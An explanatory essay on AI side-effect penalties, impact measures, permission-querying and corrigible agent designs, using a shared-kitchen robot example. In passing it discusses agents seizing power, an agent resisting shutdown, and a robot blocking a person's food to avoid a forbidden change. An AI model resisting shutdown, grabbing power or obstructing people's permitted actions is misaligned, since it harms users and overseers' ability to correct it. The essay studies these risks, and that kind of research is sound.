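When gains count as well as losses, the weights make the penalty for destroying her sandwich larger than the penalty for keeping it from her, while equal weights do not. When only losses count, the weights more than double the penalty for throwing the sandwich away, but the robot still incurs no penalty for shelving it.

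Weights cannot settle the conflict between the diner and the owner of the rescued vase, because a weight sets how much a change counts but not whether the change is an improvement. The designer could set the weight of "vase whole" to zero, but then the robot could also smash a vase without penalty. Someone has to specify, for each object, whether keeping it is good or bad.

Lindner and colleagues use a chemical plant to argue for such judgments. An AI system controls production and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction yields 2 tonnes of toxic waste and another yields 5 tonnes of oxygen, with equal output. The system picks the toxic reaction at any penalty weight that lets the plant run. Attaching values to the waste products would reverse its choice, and would also let the system remove carbon dioxide from the air without a penalty. But the designer would need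 value functions that remain valid in every state the system might reach, and Lindner and colleagues consider specifying them an open problem.

In the shared kitchen, the state "eaten" is the same whichever of the two people eats the sandwich. To protect the person who bought it, a designer must split that state into "eaten by the buyer" and "eaten by the other person" and weight the two differently. The weights then amount to a list of entitlements, and whoever gives the feedback sets them. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn about side effects from human oversight, and expected this to depend on how varied the situations were. They suggested using an impact penalty as a starting point so people would need to give fewer corrections.

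### The dispute over human concepts

Stuart Armstrong's comment about the pedestrian and the pigeon started a longer argument under Vika's post. The commenters called the missing knowledge "semantic structure", meaning information about what things in the world are and how they matter to people. Koen Holtman described a vehicle that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He asked whether Vika really thought a designer could capture people's particular views about how these compare by tuning constants in a formula for lost options.

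Turner answered that a clean solution to his main concern, stopping an agent from seizing power, would not require semantic structure, if one exists. He expected designers to solve much of the problem of preventing side effects without it too, but not all of it, because the choice between cats and pigeons depends on values.

Holtman was more concerned with what people must be able to describe than with what the agent must understand. In his work on corrigibility (an agent's openness to correction and shutdown), he had wanted to define a safety property about control over an agent's future rewards. To do so, he had to add elements to his model that the agent's reward function did not need.

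Vika replied that she wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but doubted that impact measures could avoid it altogether. An agent might learn what it needs to set the weights without explicit instruction, for example from how people have arranged the world. Holtman objected that this only moves the human concepts somewhere else. Suppose the measure of bad impact is whether the agent's owner presses a "do not like" button. The signal is a single bit, but it depends on everything the owner knows about bad impact. A penalty for moving too far from the existing world also relies on human concepts, because that world already reflects many human choices.

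Holtman's objection is the stronger one about entitlements. Turner may be right that a designer can limit an agent's power without distinguishing a sandwich from a vase. But the two people in the kitchen might press the button on different occasions, and the designer has to decide which of them gets the button.

### Asking for permission

Some methods let the agent ask the user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it has not been told about. The agent treats the third group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

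In the paper's gridworld, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Three slower routes require opening a door, and two of those also require moving a box that might hold something fragile. Only the user knows what the boxes contain. An algorithm first discards features, such as a third box and another door, that no best route would change, whatever the user's answers. The robot then asks about at most k of the remaining features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different one.

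Suppose the kitchen robot can ask about one object. Airing the room is worth 10 if it may move the plate, 9 if it may move a chair and 6 if it may move neither. If it asks about the plate, the worst case is that the plate is forbidden and the chair was allowed, so it scores 6 when it could have scored 9, a regret of 3. If it asks about the chair, the worst case is that the chair is forbidden and the plate was allowed, so it scores 6 when it could have scored 10, a regret of 4. To minimize its maximum regret, it asks about the plate.

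This is a property rule, since no amount of task reward lets the robot move a forbidden object without consent. Getting consent takes the user's time, and sometimes every useful plan involves a change that nobody has approved. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, aims to find a safe plan or prove that none exists while asking about as few side effects as possible. Both methods treat the user's answer as final, even if the plate belongs to someone else in the house.

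The 2018 method also has a starting-state baseline. It counts a feature as changed if it differs from its initial value, and the robot must never enter a state where a forbidden feature has changed. This causes no trouble in the gridworld, where nobody else acts. In the kitchen, if the person's sandwich is a forbidden feature, the robot's only safe plan may be to put it out of reach so the person can't eat it.

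A designer can avoid this by checking whether the robot's own action had permission, whatever happens to the sandwich. The robot needs permission to move her plate, but not to stand by while she eats. This test, called authorization, does not require predicting what would have happened otherwise. Spilling coffee on a winding road is unauthorized even if the car would have crashed by default. The tool labels in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) suit the same approach, since a guard can stop a destructive action until somebody approves it. Authorization does not help the old man, though, because a robot never needs permission to leave his tablets under the sofa.

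*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines approval with AUP. The agent has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent's best policy is always to wait for approval when it can.

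The low-impact goal uses the penalty

(1/k) Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

where each uᵢ is one of k auxiliary measures, such as whether the off-switch works, and E is its expected value under the agent's beliefs before (b) and after (b′) the action. The baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. This differs from a noop, during which the world moves on. If b′ includes what other people do in the meantime, the penalty can count a person's eating as the agent's impact, much as the starting-state baseline does, though only one step at a time.

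Turner worried that an agent whose impact is measured against the present would resist shutdown. Nayebi addresses this by ranking deference and access to the shutdown switch above limiting impact. For longer interactions, a separate condition forbids any move that would erode human control more than doing nothing would, so the design uses two reference points. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the one-round conditions for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off on average, unless the human reliably uses the switch when the agent's plan looks harmful.

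The person who gives approval therefore has a claim that no task reward can outweigh. Someone else in the kitchen whom the agent never asks depends on either the approver speaking up for her or the fourth-ranked goal.
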